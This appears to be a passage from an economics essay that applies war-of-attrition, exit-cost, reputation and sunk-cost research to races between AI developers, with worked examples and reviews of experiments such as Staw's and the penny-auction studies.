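*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) extends the game to N + K firms competing for N prizes. If firms stop paying when they leave, the K − 1 firms with the least to gain drop out immediately, even though nobody else knows what the prize is worth to them. With five developers and one prize, three leave at once and two fight. If there are three prizes, one developer leaves at once and the other four fight until another quits.

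In a race for one prize, the developer with the third-highest value for the prize should quit at the start. If it planned to quit later, then just before that date it would still need two rivals to leave before it could win, and that won't happen in the time it has left. Its last few weeks of spending would be wasted, so it should quit a few weeks earlier. The same reasoning applies to that earlier date, and so on back to the start.

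If firms instead keep paying after they give up, each firm's quitting date doesn't depend on how many rivals there are or on what they do. Klemperer and Bulow give the example of a contest over a technical standard. Every firm loses money until the industry settles on a standard, even if it has abandoned its own design. Levin compares this to a faculty meeting where even people who have volunteered for a committee must stay until enough others have.

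An AI developer that drops out saves most of the cost of the next AI model but remains exposed to any danger its rivals create by racing, so it probably falls between these two cases. Several companies have stayed at the frontier together, which is consistent with the war-of-attrition model if they expect more than one winner or if leaving saves them less than it appears to.

### Which firms leave a shrinking industry

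Economists have mostly tested these ideas on declining industries, where some firms must leave and each would prefer that a rival did. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, gives the example of Borders and Barnes & Noble, two American bookshop chains that were losing customers to Amazon. Borders lost money from 2006 until it went bankrupt in 2011, but it cut its superstores only from 528 in 2005 to 511 in 2009. Almost 70 percent of the two chains' shops overlapped, and one bank estimated that Barnes & Noble would pick up more than half of the business Borders left behind.

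*Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) predicts that larger firms will leave a declining market first if all firms have the same unit costs and must either run at full size or close. Suppose demand is falling steadily, and a large firm could survive alone until year 10, while a small firm could survive alone until year 15. The large firm will leave in year 10, so the small firm will put up with losses in year 9 to get the profitable years that follow. The large firm can see this, so it has no reason to spend year 9 losing money. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the large firm should leave as soon as the two can't both make a profit.

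Large firms with lower costs can outlast smaller rivals, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly big. *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) shows that if firms can shrink gradually, the large ones cut capacity first, until they are the size of their smaller rivals.

The evidence on this is mixed. Lieberman's *Exit from Declining Industries* (1990) looked at 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small and that small plants closed more often, as one would expect if small plants had higher costs. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close, which fits the prediction about capacity.

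### Measuring the delay in American cinemas

Takahashi estimated how long firms hold out, using data on American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking away their audiences. The data cover 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties, each of which had at most ten cinemas at the start. Almost every cinema had a single screen, so it couldn't shrink, only stay open or close. Its owner could see how many people went to a rival cinema, but not what the rival paid in rent or earned from snacks. By 1955, 1,836 of the cinemas had closed.

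Takahashi estimated a version of Fudenberg and Tirole's model with more than two firms. Counties with a single cinema show how television affected closures where there was no rival to outlast. The number of cinemas in each county in 1949 helps show how much competitors cut into one another's profits. Takahashi then chose the model's parameters to match the closures in all the counties, including how many came early, and used the fitted model to calculate when cinemas would have closed if they had known each other's costs, or if a planner had closed them to maximise the industry's total profit.

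In markets where there was a delay, cinemas closed an average of 2.7 years later than in the planner's schedule. Ordinary competition accounted for 96 percent of this delay. A cinema that was still making a little money stayed open, although its rivals would have gained more from its closure than it would have lost. Only 0.1 years, or about five weeks, came from cinemas running at a loss in the hope that a rival with unknown costs would close first. This part of the delay was about eight weeks in counties that started with two cinemas. Together, the two kinds of delay cost the median market 4.9 percent of its profits, almost all of it due to ordinary competition.

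The 2.7 years therefore does not measure how long firms will compete at a loss. The cinemas are evidence against very long wars of attrition, at least when the market is shrinking.

Takahashi then simulated the same counties with television held at its initial level, so that demand stayed constant. Some cinemas never left and some left at once, but others held out for a long time. In two-cinema counties, the delay from private information rose from eight weeks to 1.8 years. Falling demand makes waiting more expensive each year and the eventual monopoly less valuable, so without it cinemas have less reason to leave. Takahashi likens this case to battles over new technologies. The 1.8 years comes from a simulation of a hypothetical cinema market, so we can't use it to estimate how many years an AI race would last, but the direction of the effect seems right.

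### What carries over to a technology race

A technology race resembles these industries in that a few firms have high fixed costs, each gains if another leaves, and none knows exactly how long the others can afford to continue. But it lacks the steady decline that Ghemawat and Nalebuff rely on. They reason backward from a date when even a firm with no rivals would close, much as O'Neill solved the dollar auction by reasoning backward from the last possible bid. If the prize may be growing, the developers have no such date to start from, and there is no particular reason to expect the largest to leave first.

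Spending also does more in a technology race. A cinema that stays open another year gains only the chance that its rival will close, while a developer may also reach the goal. Suppose each developer has a chance s per year of winning outright, which ends the race. Staying is now worth v(h + s) a year, so the concession rate that keeps a rival indifferent is

h = c/v − s.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, competing costs each developer 10 a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of success each year. Each developer then concedes at a rate of 5 percent a year instead of 10 percent. The race still lasts five years on average, but half of all races now end in a breakthrough and half in a concession. If the chance of success is above 10 percent a year, neither developer ever quits, because the research is worth paying for even against a rival that will never leave. Optimistic developers may hold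 out for this reason alone, and if they are wrong, they lose as much as in any other war of attrition.

The winner's position is also less secure. Unlike a closed cinema, a developer that stops frontier work remains a competitor, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that its earnings depend on how far its rival advances afterwards. If the rival soon stops too, the firm that stopped first may lose very little. A developer might also stop without anyone outside noticing, whereas rivals could see a cinema close. In the basic game, the survivor stops spending as soon as its opponent quits, but a developer that doesn't know its rival has quit will keep spending.

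## How exit costs and public stakes delay or block leaving

In the basic war of attrition, a developer that gives up just stops paying. Real firms often can't leave so cheaply, because they have bought equipment that nobody else wants, signed contracts that penalise them for stopping, or said publicly that they will win. The examples below add such exit costs to the basic model. They keep a prize v of 100 and a yearly cost c of 10, and add a discount rate r of 5 percent, so that putting off a payment of 100 for a year saves 5. (In Levin's formula above, r meant the ratio of the two prizes.) The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a published study.

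### Inputs paid for in advance

Suppose each developer's inputs cost 10 units a year, and it has already paid 6 of each year's 10. Quitting now saves only 4 units a year, so each developer's concession rate, c/v, falls from 10 to 4 percent a year. Either developer's exit ends the race, so the race ends at a rate of 8 percent a year and lasts 12.5 years on average instead of 5. Each developer's expected new spending is still 50 units, because 4 a year for 12.5 years equals 10 a year for 5.

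Each developer also uses up the inputs it bought earlier, worth 75 to it over 12.5 years. The average race therefore consumes 125 per developer instead of 50. This is a good reason to hesitate before paying in advance, but it no longer applies once a developer has paid.

Paying in advance has this effect only if the inputs have no other use. If a developer could rent out its chips for 6 a year, it would give up that income by staying, and its avoidable cost would still be 10. The effect also ends when the prepaid inputs run out. If they last five years, the concession rate returns to 10 percent after that. But 67 percent of races are still going then, compared with 37 percent if nobody had paid in advance.

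### A price for leaving

Now suppose that both developers again pay the full 10 a year, and that whichever leaves must also pay an exit cost, X. The winner never pays it. This changes the earlier comparison between leaving now and staying for a short period dt in two ways. The rival's quitting is now worth v + X, the prize plus the exit cost avoided, and staying also saves rX·dt in interest by postponing the exit cost. A developer is indifferent when

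h(v + X) + rX = c, and therefore h = (c − rX)/(v + X).

With an exit cost of 100, delaying exit saves 5 a year in interest, which halves the net cost of waiting. Outlasting the rival is worth 200 instead of 100. Each rival's concession rate therefore falls by three quarters, to 2.5 percent a year, and the average race lasts 20 years.

| Exit cost, X | Concession rate per year | Average length of race | Expected spending per firm | Chance of lasting over 10 years |
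|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 years | 50 | 14% |
| 50 | 5% | 10 years | 100 | 37% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 20 years | 200 | 61% |
| 150 | 1% | 50 years | 500 | 82% |
| 200 | 0 | never ends | no limit | 100% |

Paying 10 a year forever has a present value of c/r, or 200. Once the exit cost, X, reaches that amount, a developer does at least as well by continuing forever, even against a rival that will never give up. "Blocked exit" means that X has reached c/r and neither rival leaves.

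The exit cost needed to block leaving depends on the yearly bill a developer would avoid by leaving. If the developers have paid for inputs in advance and can avoid only 4 a year, this threshold falls from 200 to 80. An exit cost of 100, which would otherwise mean a 20-year race, then prevents anyone from leaving. If the yearly bill rises to 40, the threshold rises to 800. A higher discount rate also lowers the threshold. At 10 percent, an exit cost of 100 is enough to block exit, because the firm gives future bills less weight relative to a penalty due today.

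Exit costs also remove a limit on how much the rivals can expect to lose. In the dollar auction and the basic war of attrition, nobody expects to lose money, because anyone can leave for nothing. If leaving costs 100, a developer that is indifferent between leaving and staying must expect to lose 100 by staying too. On average, the two will spend 300 between them, including exit costs, on a prize of 100. A developer that foresaw this would not enter unless it had some reason to think its rival would leave quickly.

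Such hopes can still come true while X is below 200. If Alice will never quit, Bob does better to pay 100 to leave than to pay 10 a year forever, so there is still an equilibrium in which one side leaves at once. When X is above 200, that equilibrium no longer exists, because Bob stays even if he is certain that Alice will never leave.

### A stake that grows

The reputational stake may start small and grow as a developer makes more promises to investors and the public. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by s = 20 a year. (The previous section used s for the yearly chance of a breakthrough.) Waiting now has the further disadvantage of making a later exit more expensive, so the concession rate becomes

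h = (c + s − rX)/(v + X).

The concession rate starts at 30 percent a year, three times the rate with no exit cost, because a developer that plans to leave should do so before the exit cost rises. The rate falls to 12.5 percent by year 5 and to about 7 percent just before year 10. At year 10 the stake reaches 200, exit is blocked, and the rate drops to zero.

| Years since the start | Races still going, no exit cost | Races still going, growing stake |
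|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 58% |
| 5 | 37% | 15% |
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 6% |

Half of the races with a growing stake end within 16 months, compared with three and a half years when leaving is free. But each developer has a 24 percent chance of reaching year 10, so both reach it in about 6 percent of races, and those races never end. Each developer then pays 10 a year forever for a prize that neither will collect. The formula leaves out breakthroughs and bankruptcies, either of which could still end the race.

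The 6 percent figure also depends on the two developers being alike. If both know that Alice's stake is growing slightly faster, they know that she will be the first to become unable to leave, and that Bob will then have to. Alice therefore has good reason to stay in as that date approaches, so Bob should leave before then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so Bob should leave on the first day. Public stakes are most likely to trap both developers when neither can tell whose stake will block exit first.

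Some exit costs shrink with time, such as the penalty for ending a contract that has only a few years left. Suppose the penalty is 50 and falls by 8 a year. Waiting a year saves 8 on the penalty and about 2.5 in interest, slightly more than the 10 it costs to stay, so nobody leaves yet. Once the penalty has fallen below 40, waiting saves less than it costs and developers begin to leave. A shrinking penalty therefore delays exit, while a growing stake encourages developers to leave early and prevents those who remain from leaving later.

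### Leaders who pay for backing down

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between states as a war of attrition in which each leader can escalate, back down or attack at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers domestic political damage, called the audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Each leader knows their own expected cost of war but not the other's.

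*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) analyses a close variant of this model, in which a leader concedes at a rate equal to the growth of the other side's audience cost divided by the sum of the prize and that cost. If the cost grows by s a year, the rate is s/(v + X), which is the formula above without the yearly bill and the interest.

A leader reaches the point of no return when backing down would be worse for them than war. Leaders who would lose fairly little in a war reach that point during the crisis and never back down, while those who would lose a great deal back down before reaching it. In a capability race, the alternative to backing down is to keep paying, so c/r replaces the cost of war.

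Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, distinguish two effects of public threats in Fearon's argument. A leader who risks punishment at home for backing down shows that they are serious. The threat can also give the leader a new reason to fight, which is to avoid that punishment. If the other side sees this in time, it gives way. If both leaders lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they may fight over something that neither initially thought worth a war.

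Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that visible differences in military strength have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Özyurt shows that a stake that grows faster can be a disadvantage if some leaders would never back down for reasons of their own. Let z be the chance that a leader is of this kind, and w the cost of war. If the two sides are otherwise alike, the one whose audience cost grows faster has the advantage only if

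v/w > z/(1 − z).

With a prize of 100 and a cost of war of 200, this requires z to be below one third. Above that, the slower-growing stake is better. A leader whose stake grows fast loses more by waiting, so the opponent has to concede at a higher rate to keep that leader indifferent. An opponent that still hasn't conceded therefore soon starts to look like one that never will. A stake that starts larger but grows no faster always helps. In this model, a developer trying to scare off a rival would do better to make one large commitment at the beginning than to raise its stake faster every year.

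Surveys suggest that leaders do face audience costs. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country that wants the United States to close a military base. Some read that the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader made no threat. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. These perceptions matter because a stake can persuade a rival to leave only if the rival knows about it. The drop was about the same whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship, which is evidence against Fearon's view that democracies can tie their hands more effectively.

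However, leaders who back down can reduce public disapproval by explaining why. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Trump and Obama could both do this by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and that even Democrats accepted this from Trump. A developer could presumably give investors a similar explanation for leaving a race, in which case leaving would hurt its reputation less than its earlier promises suggest.

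There is less support for the assumption that the cost keeps growing. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* reports that a 2007 study by Michael Tomz found a higher cost for backing down once fighting had begun, but no such increase from displays of force beforehand. Fearon's model requires that a leader can build up the cost gradually during a crisis, which may not be possible.

The historical evidence for audience costs is also weak. Snyder and Borghard found hardly any in crises since 1945. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough that they could back down, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent. People also cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. The authoritarian governments that received these threats did not seem to reason about domestic audiences as the theory requires. Where audience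 costs did appear, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start.

Audience costs may be hard to observe because they work. A leader who expects heavy punishment for backing down will avoid threats that they might not carry out, so historians will see few leaders punished. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain leaders' preference for vague threats, which suggests that they are trying to avoid being locked in.

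I would put more weight on the fixed exit cost than on the steadily growing one, because the surveys provide better evidence that a stake exists than that it grows.

 

Voters judging a president may also differ from investors judging a firm, and none of these studies covers companies.

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a 2022 replication study, found that people punish a leader who abandons a promise to fight, but not one who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. If the same is true of firms, a developer will find it harder to break a promise to keep racing than a promise to hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to states competing over AI and adds that the gains from powerful AI might be so large that ordinary audience costs would not deter a government from breaking its word.

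Whether a rival backs down also depends on what it expects to happen afterward. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) treats disputes as part of a long relationship, in which a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace to last. A developer similarly has little reason to accept a high exit cost if it expects to be drawn back into the race a year later.

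### A reputation for never quitting

A firm can also gain by making its rival believe that it will never leave. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), the classic analysis, models a monopolist that faces a series of potential competitors, one in each of its markets. A competitor gains ½ if it enters and the monopolist gives way, loses ½ if the monopolist fights, and gets nothing if it stays out. Fighting costs the monopolist 1, while giving way costs it only its monopoly in that market.

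If everyone knows these payoffs, the monopolist never fights. It gives way in the last market because it has no later competitors to deter. Competitors can work this out, so fighting in the second-to-last market would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first market.

If there is a 10 percent chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, even an ordinary monopolist would fight any competitor that entered early, because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary and invite everyone else in. Competitors expect this and stay out, so the ordinary monopolist collects its profits in those markets without having to fight. With 20 competitors, the first 17 never enter. If the chance is only 1 percent, the first 14 still stay out.

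When both sides have a reputation to protect, the result is more like a price war. Kreps and Wilson find that both may keep fighting even if each is almost certain from the start to lose money in the short run.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the same idea to two bargainers, each of whom may be an obstinate type that never lowers its demand. Ordinary bargainers imitate the obstinate ones, so the bargaining becomes the war of attrition with stubborn types described in the previous section. Concessions stop on the date when each side becomes certain the other is obstinate.

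In the basic race, with a concession rate of 10 percent and a 1 percent chance that each developer is obstinate, that date comes after 46 years. If a developer is still racing after 10 years, its rival's estimate of the chance that it is obstinate has risen from 1 percent to only 2.7 percent, and after 30 years to 20 percent. With an exit cost of 100, the estimate rises even more slowly, to only 1.3 percent after 10 years. This is because almost any developer would stay when the exit cost is high, so staying is weak evidence of obstinacy.

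An ordinary developer gains nothing on average by imitating an obstinate one if both rivals look equally obstinate, since each still expects to break even. It gains by looking slightly more obstinate than its rival. In the earlier example of a 2 percent chance against 1 percent, the rival gives up immediately half the time, which is worth 50, or half the prize, to the developer that seems more obstinate. Myatt similarly concludes that players may have reason to spend effort on appearing to value the prize more than they do.

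Abreu and Gul also find that delay disappears as the chance of an obstinate type shrinks to zero. But their bargainers can choose how much to demand, and a more modest demand makes the other side readier to accept. Two evenly matched rivals for a single prize cannot moderate their demands in this way, so the delay remains.

Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer had people play a version of Abreu and Gul's game that included obstinate types, and found that ordinary players imitated them.

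A reputation of this kind can become an exit cost. If a firm expects to face other rivals later, giving up now reveals that it is ordinary, and it loses the concessions those rivals would have made. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this loss is large when many competitors remain and vanishes in the last market. A firm that sees the current race as the last one that matters therefore has less reason to protect its reputation.

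### Staying in case things improve

A firm may also stay in business through a period of losses when it has no rival to outlast. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that firms often operate at a loss for long periods, and explains this by the value of keeping their options open. Leaving is hard to reverse, so a firm that leaves gives up the chance to benefit cheaply from a recovery.

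Suppose a developer with no rival is losing 10 a year. In a year it will learn whether its market has recovered. There is a 20 percent chance that it will have, which would make the business worth 100. Otherwise the developer will lose 10 a year forever if it stays. If it had to choose now between leaving and staying for good, it should leave, because the likely losses far outweigh the possible gain. But it can stay for one year and then decide. Waiting costs 10 and gives it a 20 percent chance of owning a business worth 100 at the end of the year. That chance is worth about 19 today, so staying for the year is worth about 9.

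This calculation assumes that the developer could not return after leaving. If it could leave now and return for free after a recovery, it would save the 10 and lose nothing. Staying is better only if returning would cost more than about 52. So a developer that would have to rebuild a research team and catch up with newer models has more reason to stay than one that could easily restart.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose price moves at random. The firm enters only when the price is above its running cost plus the interest on its entry cost, and leaves only when the price has fallen below its running cost minus the interest on its exit cost. With a running cost of 10 a year, an exit cost of 100 and an interest rate of 5 percent, a firm that was certain of the future would stay as long as its revenue was above 5 a year. This threshold is the same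 c − rX as in the formula for the concession rate. Uncertainty lowers the exit price further. Between the entry and exit prices, a firm neither enters nor leaves, and Dixit found that this gap is substantial even when sunk costs are small.

But uncertainty doesn't always delay exit. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a research project with an unpredictable outcome and found that a firm may abandon it early, sometimes while the project still has positive expected profits. That case seems closer to a capability race than Dixit's, in which a firm faces a fluctuating price. Option value may therefore be a reason for a developer to stay, but this needs to be shown in each case.

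### Capacity built to deter rivals

In a 1980 article on investment and entry deterrence, Dixit also showed how a firm can use sunk costs to keep a competitor out. A firm that builds a large plant before its competitor arrives has already paid for the capacity, so producing more costs it little. The competitor can see that the firm will go on producing a lot, and may decide not to enter.

Something similar can happen between two firms that are already competing. Suppose each earns 7 a year while both are active and has costs of 10 a year, all of which it could avoid by leaving. Each loses 3 a year by staying. If Alice's firm permanently prepays 6 a year of its costs, leaving would save it only 4 a year and give up the 7 it earns. It will never leave, even though it still loses 3 a year on its total costs. Bob's firm can't outlast it and should leave.

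If Bob's firm has made the same investment, however, neither firm will leave, because each still covers its remaining costs. Each investment made sense as a way to drive out the other firm, but each firm now loses 3 a year overall compared with never having invested.

The war of attrition gives another reason for caution. Suppose one developer invests to cut its avoidable cost to 4 while its rival still pays 10. In the random equilibrium, the rival then concedes at only 4 percent a year, while the developer that invested still concedes at 10 percent and so wins just two times in seven. As before, the side in the weaker position oddly holds out longer. Investment deters a rival only if both sides take it to mean that the rival should be the one to leave.

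The political scientist Branislav Slantchev describes a military version of this danger. Mobilising troops costs money immediately and makes a country readier to fight, so it is both a sunk cost and a commitment. A country that is unsure of its opponent may mobilise enough that it would rather not back down, but too little to make the opponent back down.

### How this differs from the sunk-cost fallacy

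In all the cases above, past spending matters only because it changes what happens next, so staying is not the sunk-cost fallacy. But outsiders find the two hard to tell apart, because the firms that have spent the most also tend to have the largest exit costs and the most to lose by having to start again. O'Brien and Folta (2009) argue that the tendency to stay after heavy investment is real but rational, because a firm should leave only when its expected losses exceed the value of the option to stay. This argument probably excuses too much, since the option to wait can justify some losses but not unlimited ones, and a manager who is really protecting their own reputation can give the same explanation.

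The explanations make different predictions. If firms stay to keep their options open, they should leave sooner when the future becomes clearer or when returning becomes cheaper. If exit costs keep them in the race, they should leave when a contract expires or someone offers to buy their equipment. A firm committing the sunk-cost fallacy would stay in all these cases, because none of these changes reduces what it has already spent.

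## Escalation of commitment: what experiments show

The sunk-cost fallacy is easier to detect in experiments than in business decisions, because an experimenter can vary how much people have already spent while keeping their future prospects the same. Psychologists have run such experiments for fifty years. Most put one person in charge of a failing project, and only a few include a rival who might quit.

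### Staw's experiment and its replications

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a financial officer at a company with falling earnings. Some first chose which of the company's two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. The remaining students made only the second decision, after reading that another officer had made the first. Within each group, some saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and the rest saw the reverse.

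Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division about $13 million of the new money if it had done badly and about $9.2 million if it had done well. Across the whole experiment, personal responsibility raised the allocation by about half a standard deviation (0.49), and bad results raised it by slightly more (0.55). The two together had the largest effect. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people put in more money to show that they had been right the first time.

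The experiment doesn't show that these students made a mistake. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) point out in *Escalation Bias* that nobody had enough information to work out which division would earn more on the new money, so either choice was defensible. For example, a struggling division might need the money more.

Responsibility also may not have been the cause. Staw's design can't separate responsibility from preference, because students who picked the consumer division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who inherited that choice would have picked the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found that people who merely preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much as people who were responsible for it.

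Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether bad news makes people invest more. Armstrong and colleagues knew of many successful replications and expected another, but found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 students in total. They used Staw's figures but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the original task with 400 Americans recruited online. The table shows how much of the new money people gave to the division they had chosen earlier.

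| Experiment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw | 65% | 46% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven comparisons | 54% | 55% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

The evidence that responsibility matters is somewhat stronger, but mixed. In the 2025 replication, people who had made the first choice gave the division they had chosen $2.5 million more than other people did after good results, and $1.4 million more after bad ones. The overall effect was 0.41 standard deviations, close to Staw's. But Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to whichever division was doing well. In another experiment by Dhanda and colleagues, 568 people imagined a bet on whether a bus would come soon, and being responsible for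 the bet didn't make them any keener to continue it.

People may well favour a project because they chose it, but the evidence that failure makes them spend more is mixed. Any such effect may also be brief. McCain (1986), in *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure*, tested 100 business students and argued that people escalate early in a failing investment and then withdraw. If that is right, continued investment in a long race would need another explanation.

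### Does past spending itself matter?

Staw varied who had made the earlier decision, but not how much it had cost. Arkes and Blumer varied the cost. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the budget. Another 60 students had to decide whether to spend $1 million to start developing the same inferior plane, with nothing already spent on it, and only 10 said yes.

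Optimism might explain some of the gap between 85 percent and 17 percent, because students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent for those who hadn't. But a difference of seven percentage points seems far too small to explain the whole gap. The two versions of the story also differ in closeness to completion as well as past spending, and a nearly finished plane may look like a safer bet than an employee's suggestion.

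Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment avoids this problem. They sold the same season tickets at a university theatre to 60 people, some at the full price of $15 and others at a random discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with either discount used 3.3. Over the last five plays there was no significant difference.

Ticket prices were assigned at random, so keenness on theatre can't explain why some people paid more. This is the cleanest of the experiments here, but the evidence is thin. The final sample was 54 people, and the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. A $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, which is odd if people were trying to get their money's worth.

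Arkes and Blumer explain the effect partly by prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses. Each further loss hurts less than the one before, so someone who is already down 80 will hardly notice another 10 but would feel much better if they got back to zero. They therefore accept bets they would have refused at the start. An older study of racetrack betting fits this explanation. It found that long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

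The other part of their explanation is that people hate to look wasteful. Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three later studies by Arkes on this idea and found the same result in two. In one of those, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

The sunk cost effect is less reliable when people make real choices. Białek and colleagues describe work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the opposite in a real task. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) found more support for the effect in *Evaluating the sunk cost effect*. Their participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for one that was better in every respect, but 23 percent kept the worse ticket. About a third of this was due to people's ordinary reluctance to part with something they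 own.

Reviews that pool many experiments give stronger support for escalation. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, by Wang, combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk cost effect. The broadest review is *Cleaning up the big muddy*, by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012). It found that people escalated more when they had already spent more money or time, were close to completing the project, were confident, or were responsible for the original choice. They escalated less when they knew what else they could do with the money. Whether others would evaluate the decision in public made little difference.

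Past spending and closeness to completion probably have the strongest support among these causes, though many experiments don't separate their effects. Responsibility has moderate support. Reviews of this kind depend on what researchers chose to publish, so the failed replications should be given more weight than their number alone would justify.

### Bidding against a live rival

None of this involves a rival, but in a race, each side often stays because the other might leave. The psychologist Allan Teger studied this kind of contest by running dollar auctions in the laboratory, described in *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). Bidders often bid more than a dollar. At first they mostly said they wanted to make money, and then that they wanted to limit their losses. As the bids rose further, they talked more about beating the other person, saving face or punishing them.

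If these reports are accurate, a bidder who began by wanting a dollar also comes to want to win, which raises v, and may dread the humiliation of giving in, which raises X. Either change would lower the concession rate in the war of attrition, even without the sunk cost fallacy. But people sometimes misjudge their own motives, and someone who has just bid $1.50 for a dollar has a reason to look for a justification. Teger's auctions can show that bidders' explanations changed as the bids rose, but not that the new motives caused the later bids.

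Other experiments have found less fighting than theory predicts. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2010) compared the war of attrition with a first-price all-pay auction, in which every player pays their single bid and the highest bidder wins. Players overbid in the all-pay auctions, as they had in many earlier experiments, but in the wars of attrition they systematically gave up sooner than they would in equilibrium. The modest bids in Ferraz and Houf's live dollar auction also suggest that runaway bidding is far from inevitable.

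In these laboratory contests, the experimenter sets the prize and the costs, and can calculate what equilibrium players would do. But early quitting is hard to interpret, because a player may dislike risk or expect the opponent to be stubborn. Even a player prone to the sunk-cost fallacy could quit early, before the costs build up.

Penny auctions provide evidence from people spending their own money. In these online auctions, each bid costs a nonrefundable fee, raises the price slightly and adds a few seconds to a clock. When the clock runs out, the last bidder can buy the item at the final price, which is usually low. Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, analysed about 166,000 of these auctions.

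The sellers' average profit margin was more than 50 percent. In any equilibrium where bidding continues, they should make no profit, because each bid should break even on average, just as each raise does in the dollar auction. Augenblick explained the profits by assuming that bidders become more reluctant to leave as their fees add up. If so, the auctions should become less and less likely to end, compared with the rate at which a bid would break even, and he found that they did. Bidders slowly learned to avoid the mistake.

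A falling rate of quitting would not by itself show escalation of commitment. In the war of attrition with private information, the rate can fall simply because the least committed players leave first. But players in that model don't lose money on average, and the penny auction bidders did, so the sellers' profits are stronger evidence. It is still possible that the bidders left at the end were those who enjoyed gambling. Arkes and Blumer randomly varied what people paid for theatre tickets, but nobody assigned the bidders' past fees at random.

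These results also come from a self-selected group. Anyone who understood penny auctions could stay away, and the bidders who remained kept the sellers in business. The founders and investors in an AI race are self-selected too, probably for confidence, a trait that Sleesman and colleagues associate with escalation.

### When persistence serves the decision-maker

A manager may continue a project despite knowing that it is failing. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models a manager who learns privately that an earlier choice was a poor one. Switching to a better project would help the firm, but it would also reveal the poor choice and make the manager look less skilled, since skilled managers choose badly less often. If the damage to the manager's reputation would be large enough, the manager continues the original project.

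The firm loses money even though the manager has made no error. This happens only if the manager knows something the owners don't and the owners judge the manager's skill by whether the manager changes course. If the owners could see the same bad news, the manager would have nothing to hide and would switch.

Persistence can also be good for the firm. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that past spending is informative about how much work remains. Suppose that one of ten equally promising methods will work, each costs 10 to try, and success is worth 40. Finding the right method takes five and a half attempts on average, at a cost of 55, so the search isn't worth starting. But after five failures, finding it among the remaining five takes three more attempts on average, at a cost of 30, so a firm that has got this far should continue.

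The same five failures can also be a reason to stop. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the goal is impossible, and that if it is possible, the firm has a 20 percent chance of reaching it each year. The chance of success in the first year is then 10 percent. After five years without success, the firm should conclude that the goal is probably impossible, and the chance of success in the next year is only about 5 percent. Whether past spending without success is a reason to continue therefore depends on what the firm believes about the problem. An AI developer could defend either view, since failing to reach a capability may mean that it is close or that the approach doesn't work.

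These explanations predict different things, which the table summarises for a project that is doing badly.

| Change | If the cause is a bias | If the manager is hiding bad news | If past spending is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners see everything the manager sees | Manager still persists | Manager stops | Manager still persists |
| A new manager takes over, with the same information | Less persistence | Less persistence | No change |
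| The firm paid more in the past only through bad luck | More persistence | No change | No change |

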